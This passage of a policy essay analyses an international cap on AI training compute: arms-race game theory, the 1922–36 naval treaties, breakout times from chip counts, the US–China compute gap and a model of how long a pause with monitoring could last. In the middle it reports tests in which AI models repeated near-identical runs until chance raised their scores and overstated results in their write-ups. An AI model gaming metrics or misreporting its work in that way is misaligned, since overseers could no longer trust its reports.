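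The game also assumes that both states are content with a world without the weapon. Ford points out that a country with a much stronger neighbour may want a bomb to make up for its weak army. It might prefer both countries having nuclear weapons to neither having them, and the threat that others will rearm would then do little to restrain it.

### What a third and a tenth state would change

A race driven by fear becomes more likely as the number of states grows. Suppose *F* is 4 in the game, and being left behind by any one rival is as bad as being left behind by several. A state with one rival does better by rearming if it thinks the chance of the rival doing so is above 50 percent. If rivals decide independently, the threshold for each falls to 29 percent with two rivals and about 7 percent with nine. A state in a group of ten would therefore do better by rearming even if it were 90 percent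 sure that each of the others would not rearm.

As the planners of 1946 hoped, having more states also makes it harder for any one of them to get away with a deliberate breakout. Suppose *F* is 8 and each rival has a 20 percent chance of catching up in time. Deterring a breakout takes a more than 25 percent chance that at least one rival catches up, so one rival is not enough. With two rivals that chance is 36 percent, and with nine it is 87 percent. If *F* is 60, even nine rivals are not quite enough to deter a breakout.

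Additional threshold states help deter a government that wants to dominate the others, but they add to the worries of one that only wants to avoid being left behind. This added worry probably matters more in the kind of crisis Schelling described, where governments are already frightened and have little time to check what others are doing.

These figures leave out how rearmament can spread. In The Nation, Schell described a chain in which Pakistan fears India, India fears China, China fears Russia and Russia fears the United States. Along such a chain, rearmament could reach countries that have no quarrel with the one that started it. Brad Roberts, another contributor to Mazarr's book, called this "wildfire" proliferation. But Peter Wilson, who worked on the RAND study, doubted that, if restarting weapons production would set off rearmament around the world, an American president would do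 it in response to anything less than an extraordinary threat.

For ten states, Ford's view that a balance at zero nuclear weapons would be more complicated than the Cold War one is more convincing than Schell's view that it would be simpler. Ten states form 45 pairs, and the states' fears of each other and the gap in how fast they could rearm would differ from pair to pair.

### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

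No group of states has ever given up nuclear weapons and then raced to rebuild them, but the great naval powers once accepted numerical limits on their most important weapon, and the limits later collapsed. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the parties largely stopped building them for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended the halt to 1936 for Britain, the United States and Japan, and limited their smaller warships.

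Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the Washington Naval Treaty relevant to an AI cap because it set numerical limits on technology that states had not yet developed. The treaty had to run for about 14 years, and any party could end it then or later by giving two years' notice, without explanation. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

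The navies held different things in reserve:

- **Japan** had built nearly up to its limits and prepared to exceed them. It designed some support ships so that it could later turn them into aircraft carriers, and a class of cruisers so that it could later replace their guns with larger ones. It made both changes after the treaties ended.
- **The United States** was well below its limits in the early 1930s, but it had by far the largest industrial base.
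- **Britain** had a large fleet and experienced shipyards, but its capacity to make armour and heavy guns had shrunk during the long halt.

Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits ended. The United States and Japan each started one later that year. The American ship took about three and a half years to enter service and the Japanese one, the *Yamato*, about four. Other governments could tell that Japan was building, but not what it was building. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked whether Japan's new ships exceeded the old limit, and when Japan refused to answer, they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. The *Yamato* was about 64,000 tons, and Japan's opponents did not learn the true size of the ship's guns until after the war.

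Leaving the treaty first did not give Japan a lasting lead. It completed two of these giant battleships, while the United States had completed ten new battleships by 1944. The Americans also built more than a hundred carriers during the war, most of them small, against fewer than twenty for Japan. How much each country could build over several years mattered most, and a limit on tonnage did not measure that. The American programme also gave Japan a reason to strike early. Japanese planners expected their navy to be strongest relative to the American one around the end of 1941 and to fall far behind after that. This resembles the danger Kahn described, although the American oil embargo was a more immediate cause of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

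The case partly supports each side's argument. Rivals responded to Japan's departure by building, as Schell would have predicted, but the prospect of that response had not kept Japan in the treaty. The race lasted years and did not produce the sudden strike Schelling might have feared from whoever finished first. It is also hard to blame the war on the end of the limits, because Japan broke with the other powers before giving notice that it would leave the treaty. It had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933.

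A compute cap resembles the naval limits more than nuclear abolition in one respect, because its parties would keep powerful systems up to the limit. But a battleship twice the permitted size was only somewhat better than a permitted one, whereas supporters of a compute cap fear that a system above the limit could be decisive, which would mean a much higher *F* in the game. The naval case also can't show whether ten parties would have done worse than two, because it involved only five parties and one collapse.

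The biggest difference may be how long the other parties have to respond. The other navies had seven years between Japan's notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty and the *Yamato*'s entry into service. For a compute cap, Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. This period is meant to let the parties stay ahead of an outsider that has the chips but still has to build a data centre to run them.

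## What a developer at the compute cap holds in reserve

A party that already runs a large data centre could exceed a compute cap well within the four months' notice that Finke recommends. But a developer can also train a model at the cap on a modest group of chips by running them for longer. Of two developers with equally large models, one could therefore be a month away from training a much bigger one, and the other several years away.

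### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run depends on its total compute, the number of chips and how fast each chip works in practice:

*time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)*

An H100 can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 percent of peak speed, each chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

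Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, and one developer owns 1,000 H100s while another owns 100,000. The small cluster reaches the cap in about 29 days and the large one in about seven hours. Both developers can train models at the cap, and an inspector who saw only the finished models could not tell which developer had the larger cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the cap, would take the small cluster about eight years and the large one about 29 days.

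These times depend on the number format and the utilisation. An H100 runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. In their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation, or about 10^15 useful FLOP per second per H100.

| Format and utilisation | 1,000 chips to 10^24 | 1,000 chips to 10^26 | 100,000 chips to 10^24 | 100,000 chips to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
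| 16-bit, 20 percent | 58 days | 16 years | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 16-bit, 40 percent | 29 days | 8 years | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 8-bit, 50 percent | 12 days | 3 years | 3 hours | 12 days |

Large clusters tend to lose more speed to communication and broken chips, so the large cluster may belong in a slower row than the small one. Even in the slowest row, it reaches 10^26 operations in two months, while the small cluster needs three years in the fastest. A faster format shortens the time a violation would take, but it doesn't change whether a run is lawful, because the number of operations stays the same.

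Training is also only part of breakout time. Staff have to prepare the data, test the set-up, recover from failures and do the post-training. They could do much of this in advance, in runs small enough to be legal, just as Iran could have done much of its weapon work before the final enrichment.

The amount of compute a dangerous system would take is also unknown. The figure of 10^26 FLOP is only an illustration, since xAI used about five times as much for Grok 4. If the true figure with today's methods were 10^28, training would take about eight years even on 100,000 chips. The negotiators with Iran, by contrast, knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs and how enriched it has to be.

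### Chips, power and data centres

Chips are only one of the ingredients of a breakout. Training at the cap requires some of the others and builds up a few of them:

| Ingredient | Does training at the cap require it? | Does training at the cap add to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under the party's own control | No, rented chips are enough | No |
| Power and data centres | Only on a small scale | No |
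| Staff | Yes | Yes, but without experience of very large runs |
| Training methods | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Yes | Somewhat |
| Weights of existing models | No | Only by one model of permitted size |

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. At a rental price of two dollars an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, which many start-ups and universities could afford. When the rental ends, the developer keeps the model and the experience but has no more chips than before.

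Rented chips are a poor basis for a breakout because their owner, or the owner's government, can cut off access. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Chinese AI companies had kept close to American ones with the help of smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and training on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three. The measures included a new Commerce Department rule on remote access, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). A developer that broke a compute cap on rented chips could expect similar treatment as soon as the owner found out.

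The location of a data centre doesn't show who controls it either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely, so their users may be in another country. In Epoch AI's list of large sites, the owner and the user are often different companies. Amazon owns a cluster at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses. G42, an Emirati company, owns a site in the United Arab Emirates intended for OpenAI. Epoch expected that site to have 250,000 H100-equivalents by this month and 2 million by January 2028.

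Breakout capacity depends mainly on who could keep the chips running if the others objected. A government with soldiers at the site might do so for a while, even if a foreign company normally used it. The Emirati site could therefore give the UAE some breakout capacity even if no Emirati company had ever trained a model at the cap. The planners of 1946 had the same worry about nuclear plants under international ownership.

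Power and buildings matter little at the cap but a great deal above it. The New Carlisle data center had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity when Epoch AI described it, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 1,000 H100-equivalents need less than two megawatts, and 100,000 need about 160. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned time for a site of about a gigawatt. A party that has stockpiled chips but has no powered site to run them in would therefore still need time before a breakout.

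China would probably get the electricity more easily than the chips. TIME reports that a chip shortage is the current constraint on Chinese AI development, and that the country's ready access to energy could become critical if it got more chips.

### Staff, methods and data

People who have trained a model at the cap know how to clean data, choose settings and recognise a run that is going wrong. Most of this knowledge carries over to a larger run. Keeping 100,000 chips working together brings further problems because some will always be failing. A team that has only used 1,000 would have to learn to handle these problems during the breakout.

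Today's leading developers have experience with such large training runs that late entrants lack. Some of that experience would probably fade as people left or changed jobs, much as Britain lost some of its capacity to make armour and heavy guns during the naval treaties. Training methods last longer, because developers can write them down and copy the code.

A larger run also needs more data, but because developers usually increase model size and data together, a run with 100 times the compute needs only about ten times the data. A developer at the cap could collect the extra text in advance at little cost, or use existing models to generate some of it. Data alone would probably not delay a breakout for long, though good data for difficult subjects is harder to find.

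### The weights of existing models

Older weights may be the most useful reserve for the companies now in the lead, because a party that breaks out can continue training an existing model instead of starting from nothing. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are over the draft's limit, and anyone can download them.

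These open models would save little computing for a breakout party. Even if all of gpt-oss-120B's training counted towards a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would cover only 5 percent. But a company that still had the weights of a model like Grok 4 wouldn't need that run, since it would already have a larger model. It could go straight to post-training, which MIRI's draft limits to 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do that much computing in about 42 minutes, and ten times as much in about seven hours.

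The quickest way for a leading developer to breach the agreement may be to train an old model further. Whether the result would be dangerous depends on how much more capability post-training can add, which is hard to predict.

An agreement could require the leading developers to destroy their most capable models. That would set them back no further than the best open models, because nobody can recall every copy of those. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the best open model performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

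### Chips, training runs and the US–China gap in 2026

By July 2026, more than 60 very large AI data centres were in operation or under construction, only three of them in China, according to Epoch AI data reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Together they came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million.

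Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese report on the same research, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, so that figure overstates its position.

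If China has 10 percent of the world's total, it has roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. This multiplies two uncertain estimates and could easily be off by a factor of two. Even 2 million would be enough for 20 clusters of the large size in the table, though China's known sites are much smaller than America's:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | About 1.1 million | Under 3 days |
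| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | About 130,000 | 22 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | About 81,000 | 36 days |

The times assume 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent. The time for Colossus 2 is probably optimistic, because coordinating a million chips is difficult. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the Horinger site at $6.4 billion.

Under a cap of 10^24, America's sevenfold lead in compute would matter less than it does today, because both countries could go 100 times over the cap within weeks. The lead would matter more afterwards, in a race to train the largest possible model, and export controls could widen it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

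The estimates also leave about 18 percent of the compute added since 2022 for all other countries, or about 8 million H100-equivalents if they hold the same share of the total. American companies own or use much of this compute, so the states where it is located don't control all of it. It is still a large amount to have spread around the world if the aim is to keep breakout capacity in few hands.

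Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in mid-2026, but developers rarely publish how much compute they use. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the newest models were probably trained with more than 10^27 FLOP.

Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to TIME. The gap may now be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months in late November, and Parekh says the American lead has grown from between three and six months to nine months. This lag measures how long Chinese companies take to match a model that already exists, often with the help of American chips and model outputs, so it should not be read as China's breakout time. A party breaking out of a cap would be trying to build something nobody had built, and probably without that help.

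### Why the reserve grows under a fixed cap

A cap on the size of training runs doesn't limit the number of chips in the world. People would still want chips to run the permitted models, just as they want enrichment plants to make fuel for reactors. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). More recent growth looks somewhat slower; *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts it at 2.6-fold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

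The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This may be the more relevant figure, because training one large model is easier at one site than across several. A cap would presumably slow this growth, since developers buy many of their chips for training, but it would not stop the growth unless the agreement also limited chips.

Better training methods get more out of the same chips, and researchers can find many of them in small runs. Muon, a training method from 2024, came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it cut the training time by 21 percent. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, later used a version of it on a model with a trillion parameters. Not every improvement works at larger scale, but a developer limited to small runs has a strong reason to look for those that do.

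These two kinds of growth multiply. Suppose a developer's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year and its methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The amount of training it could do would grow about eightfold in one year and about 60-fold in two. A developer with 1,000 chips today would need eight years to train a model as good as a 10^26 model. After two years of this growth, it would need about seven weeks.

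That is close to a worst case, because an agreement would probably reduce chip purchases, and the MIRI draft bans much of the research. But even if chips and methods each improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the same developer's breakout time would still fall from eight years to about 19 months. An estimate made on the day of signing would soon be out of date. The Iran deal avoided this problem by limiting centrifuges and the stockpile as well as the level of enrichment, whereas a cap on training runs by itself limits only the equivalent of the enrichment level.

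### Help from permitted models

Permitted models can also help people do AI research, including research on how to exceed the cap. The supply of this help is growing faster than computing capacity. Li's figure of 4.6 is the yearly growth in how much work AI agents can do on the world's installed chips.

AI companies already use this help heavily. OpenAI says its researchers use its model GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained a smaller model by itself from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major advances, but that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

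Epoch AI tested how well models do such research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing post-training method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

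Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. This gain came largely from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and overstated the results in their write-ups, so a human would have to check everything they did.

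Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data. Astra did best by partly rebuilding it, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. This result is most relevant to a breakout, because a party in a hurry would mainly need to carry out known methods on a larger scale.

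Other tests in 2026 point the same way:

- **Unpublished research questions.** Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues gave an AI system the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors scored its work at 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on ideas too early. Kapoor's group, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls this early evidence from two case studies.
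- **Timed research challenges.** In November, five models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning problems, with 12 hours and access to H100s, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.
- **Safety assessments.** The evaluation group METR concluded that Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible, as R&D World reports. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon also lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch.

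On this evidence, a party planning a breakout still needs skilled people, and a late entrant can't simply replace them with AI. But these tests mostly measure whether AI can do research alone, and a breakout team would use it alongside human experts. Kapoor's system did all of the engineering without human help, and engineering is a large part of scaling up a known method. Owen and Bye also stress how fast models are improving, so this part of the reserve could grow quickly even if the number of chips did not.

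Research of this kind would be hard to catch with a limit on compute. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the 3,000 chip-hours in Epoch's test come to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the lowest reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. Only the draft's separate ban on certain research would apply.

### Rented chips, a small cluster or a large one

Because training at the cap requires so little hardware, the most useful way to classify ceiling-level developers is by the chips they would still have in a breakout:

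| How the developer reached the cap | Time to 10^26 FLOP after a decision to break out | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| On chips rented abroad | Indefinite, if the owner cuts off access | Staff, methods, data and weights |
| On 1,000 chips of its own | About 8 years | The same, plus a small cluster |
| On 100,000 chips of its own | About 29 days | All the main ingredients |

A developer that rented its chips resembles a country that has good nuclear engineers but buys its reactor fuel abroad. Such a country has useful knowledge, but Fuhrmann and Tkach would not count it as latent because it has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. A developer that owns a small cluster is more like a country with a laboratory-scale plant, which is useful but slow. Only a developer that owns a large cluster is a threshold state in the ordinary sense.

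The line between the last two depends on how much warning other parties want. The standard in the Iran deal was one year. To reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, a developer needs about 8,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, or about 3,200 using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent. If methods improve threefold a year, the number of chips needed to train a model of the same quality falls by two-thirds each year.

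A state's chip count should include every cluster its government could take over. A country where ten companies each own 1,000 chips has no developer near the cap, but it has enough chips to exceed the cap if its government can combine them.

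## How much warning there would be if a party broke the cap

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run 100 times over the cap in about a month, but one long run might not be enough to produce a dangerous system. A party that broke out would probably also have to do new research, and other governments would have to find out and respond before it finished. Few people have tried to estimate how much time those governments would have. One proposal, in the September 2026 essay on AI breakout time, is to choose the warning time first and set the limits to fit it. Gan models how much time two rivals need for an agreement to hold, and finds that evenly matched rivals have the least time.

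### Setting the limit by the breakout time

The September essay objects to limits just below the dangerous level because permitted models would speed up research for a party that broke the agreement. It proposes a limit low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach grave danger, meaning AI that could either improve itself without human help or enable people to carry out biological attacks.

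The aim is a year of actual warning, a figure the author admits is somewhat arbitrary. Requiring a longer estimate leaves a margin for error, because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. Slow-moving institutions would still have time to act if an estimated three years turned out to be one, but probably not if an estimated one year turned out to be four months.

Governments could get the same breakout time from different sets of limits, as the negotiators with Iran could. In the essay's example, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing an older model, Claude Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips.

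The authority in charge could also tighten the limits. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority might order developers to delete their best permitted model and go back to the previous one. If someone released the weights of a model above the limit, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

The author would start by deleting some existing models. He or she estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at today's frontier would miss the target from the start. The author's "gut instinct" is that developers should destroy at least the weights of GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1.

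### How anyone would estimate it

Deleting weights can add only limited time, because the best open models would remain. The essay puts open models six to eight months behind closed ones, while Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general capability index between January and May 2026. Adding four to eight months to the essay's estimate of one to two years gives a breakout time of 16 to 32 months. This rough sum assumes that the party would advance as fast as the leading companies do now. The lower end is well short of two years, so limits on chips would have to make up the difference.

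Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a developer had deleted a model's weights. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives, so the developer could hide a copy.

The essay's most serious weakness is that it has no method for estimating the breakout time. The Iran deal could rely on a known quantity of uranium, but nobody knows how much computing and research separate GPT-6 from a system that can improve itself. An authority could measure some of this, such as how much permitted models speed up AI research, but it couldn't measure all of it without building the forbidden system.

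Forecasts cited in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give a sense of how large the errors could be. The group's staff give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. Gan reports that their median forecasts for the time from then until AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything range from 9 to 18 months. Each forecast also leaves a 10 percent chance that this stage takes longer than an upper estimate, which varies from 3.6 to 15.5 years between forecasts. A threefold margin looks small compared with that range, even though the forecasts all come from one organisation.

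Parties would also have reasons to dispute the breakout time. A company told to delete a model that earns it billions would look for experts who thought the time was longer, while a government that trailed its rivals might prefer experts who thought it was shorter.

The author rushed to publish the essay before President Trump met Xi Jinping in late September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel might help one side question the other about a suspected breakout, but it doesn't restrict what either side can do.

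### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan's model measures how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped, which avoids the question of how far away a dangerous system is.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research covers a distance *a* each month. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fraction *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops:

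*catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + u), where u = dG/a*

The ratio *u* compares the two sources of progress at the moment of the halt. When *u* is large, the follower depends heavily on the leader and slows down a lot as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn from it.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it adds only 6.7 points a month once the gap has halved. With *d* at 0.133 and *u* at 3.4, the formula gives 12 months for the follower to catch up. The leader can therefore stop for twice as long as the six months it would have if the follower kept its initial speed.

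The six- and 12-month figures are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project. It estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. In a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, Gan calculates from these figures that diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

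### Why the time shrinks during a pause

Next, Gan supposes that both countries agree to stop capability research but continue safety research. The gap between them stays constant, but each keeps adding chips. In the model, computing capacity doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The later a follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level.

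| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Does the agreement still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A leader that discovers the cheating after ten months is still ahead if the follower began on the first day of the pause, but not if the follower began a year in, because the follower then overtakes after 8.61 months. The gap between the two countries' models would look unchanged to outside observers, so it is a poor guide to how much time is left.

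Gan uses a growth rate of fourfold a year, which is higher than the recent estimate of 2.6-fold a year for the world's AI chips. With slower growth, the window would shrink more slowly, but it would still shrink as long as both sides kept adding chips.

Others expect a much steeper fall. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China deal, uses that group's estimate that ten times the compute makes a runaway period of AI self-improvement about five times faster. If compute grew 100-fold during a pause, a year-long runaway period would shrink to about two weeks. After another 100-fold increase, it would take less than a day. The AI Futures Project accepts that idle compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves.

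A notice period doesn't help much against this kind of breakout, because a party that wanted a head start wouldn't give notice. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than about 70 percent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. If a party left openly, that would let the others restart before it did or at the same time.

### How much monitoring the parties would pay for

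An agreement holds in Gan's model if cheating doesn't pay and if monitoring costs less than the agreement is worth. To find out when both are true, Gan gives each country a score for four outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Score |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

The scores assume that survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each has a 90 percent chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its share of control). That averages 2.7, and subtracting 0.2 for pausing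 leaves 2.5. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race and scores 1.0 instead of 3.2. If monitoring would produce an average of *m* findings a month about a cheat, the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops paying when:

*m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w*

The 0.383 measures the temptation to break out. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the gain from a successful breakout (2.2) and the gain from cooperation (1.5), both relative to a race. The parties need more monitoring to offset that temptation when the window is shorter. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, they need 0.032 findings a month.

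In the example, each unit of monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest workable window, 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months, and from then on at least one country does better by refusing the monitoring. Gan calls this limit the agreement's clock.

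That date moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less risky, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. Doubling the length of the takeoff from 18 months to 36 barely matters, moving the date only to month 19.1.

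In this model, a secret breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time with the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence. The risk of being caught makes cheating no better than cooperating on average, but a government that likes to gamble might still try it.

Gan's formula also shows the value of the September essay's longer breakout time. With the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, 0.056 findings a month, the chance of a breakout going undetected for the whole window would be about 51 percent over 12 months, 26 percent over two years and 14 percent over three. These percentages extend Gan's example, and the comparison is loose, because the essay's breakout time is the time to a dangerous system, while Gan's window is the time to catch a rival.

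### How soon anyone would notice

Detection would depend heavily on where the breakout took place, although Gan treats it as a single rate. At a declared data centre with inspectors, cameras and power meters, other governments might know within days, and expelling the inspectors would also warn them.

Violations that use hidden chips are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight sets of proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. They concluded that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity is the first task to become unmanageable. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. In the paper's data, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own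 them. Hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, had no known owner.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need nine to ten months to complete a 10^26 FLOP run, at the 40 percent utilisation assumed for the other clusters. Monitoring at Gan's minimum rate takes 31 months on average to produce a finding, so it would have only about a one-in-four chance of catching that run before it finished. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more parties can break the rules as the compute needed for a violation falls. Better training methods would reduce that compute, so there would be more and smaller sites to search.

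### Why near-equals have less time

The follower in Gan's main example is weak. Its own research is worth what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, and it gets most of its progress from the leader. Gan then makes the follower stronger while keeping it six months behind:

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent of progress from diffusion (main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
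| 61 percent from diffusion | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41 percent from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | Never works |
| No diffusion, the same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never works |

A follower that is six months behind the leader but has the same compute covers the gap in 4.4 months, because it has more chips now than the leader had when the leader made the same progress. If monitoring cost half as much as in the main example, the shortest workable window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin. By Gan's formula, the agreement would then last about five months.

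Judging by the American and Chinese shares of new compute, China has about a seventh as much compute as America. If Chinese researchers used their chips as productively as American ones, China would fall between the 61 and 41 percent rows, and the agreement would stop working between the third and the eighth month. This estimate combines two sets of rough numbers, but it suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for the two countries the example is meant to resemble.

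Gan also calculates how large a lead is needed for an agreement to start. If the follower gets nothing from diffusion, the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. A leader with a larger compute advantage therefore needs a smaller lead in capability.

### When both countries are at the same level

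If the two countries are equally capable, the window as Gan first defines it disappears. Any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so monitoring cannot reveal it in time.

An agreement can still work if being slightly ahead isn't enough. Suppose a breakout is decisive only when the cheat has gained as much ground as a full-speed programme covers in its first *L* months. The window, *t* months into the pause, is then:

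*window = (1/g) × ln[1 + (e^(gL) − 1) × e^(−gt)]*

Here *g* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 when capacity doubles every year. The window is *L* at the start of the pause and shrinks afterwards, because a party that starts cheating later has more chips and needs less time to make the same progress.

Take a decisive lead of 12 months. Research capacity doubles in that time, so e^(*gL*) is 2 and the window starts at 12 months. After a year it is 7.0 months, and after two years 3.9. To find when the agreement stops working, Gan sets the window equal to *W*, the shortest workable one:

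*last month = (1/g) × ln[(e^(gL) − 1) ÷ (e^(gW) − 1)]*

With *W* at 6.89 months, the answer is month 12.4, about half a year earlier than in the main example.

| Lead needed to be decisive | Window after two years | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 months | Never works |
| 9 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
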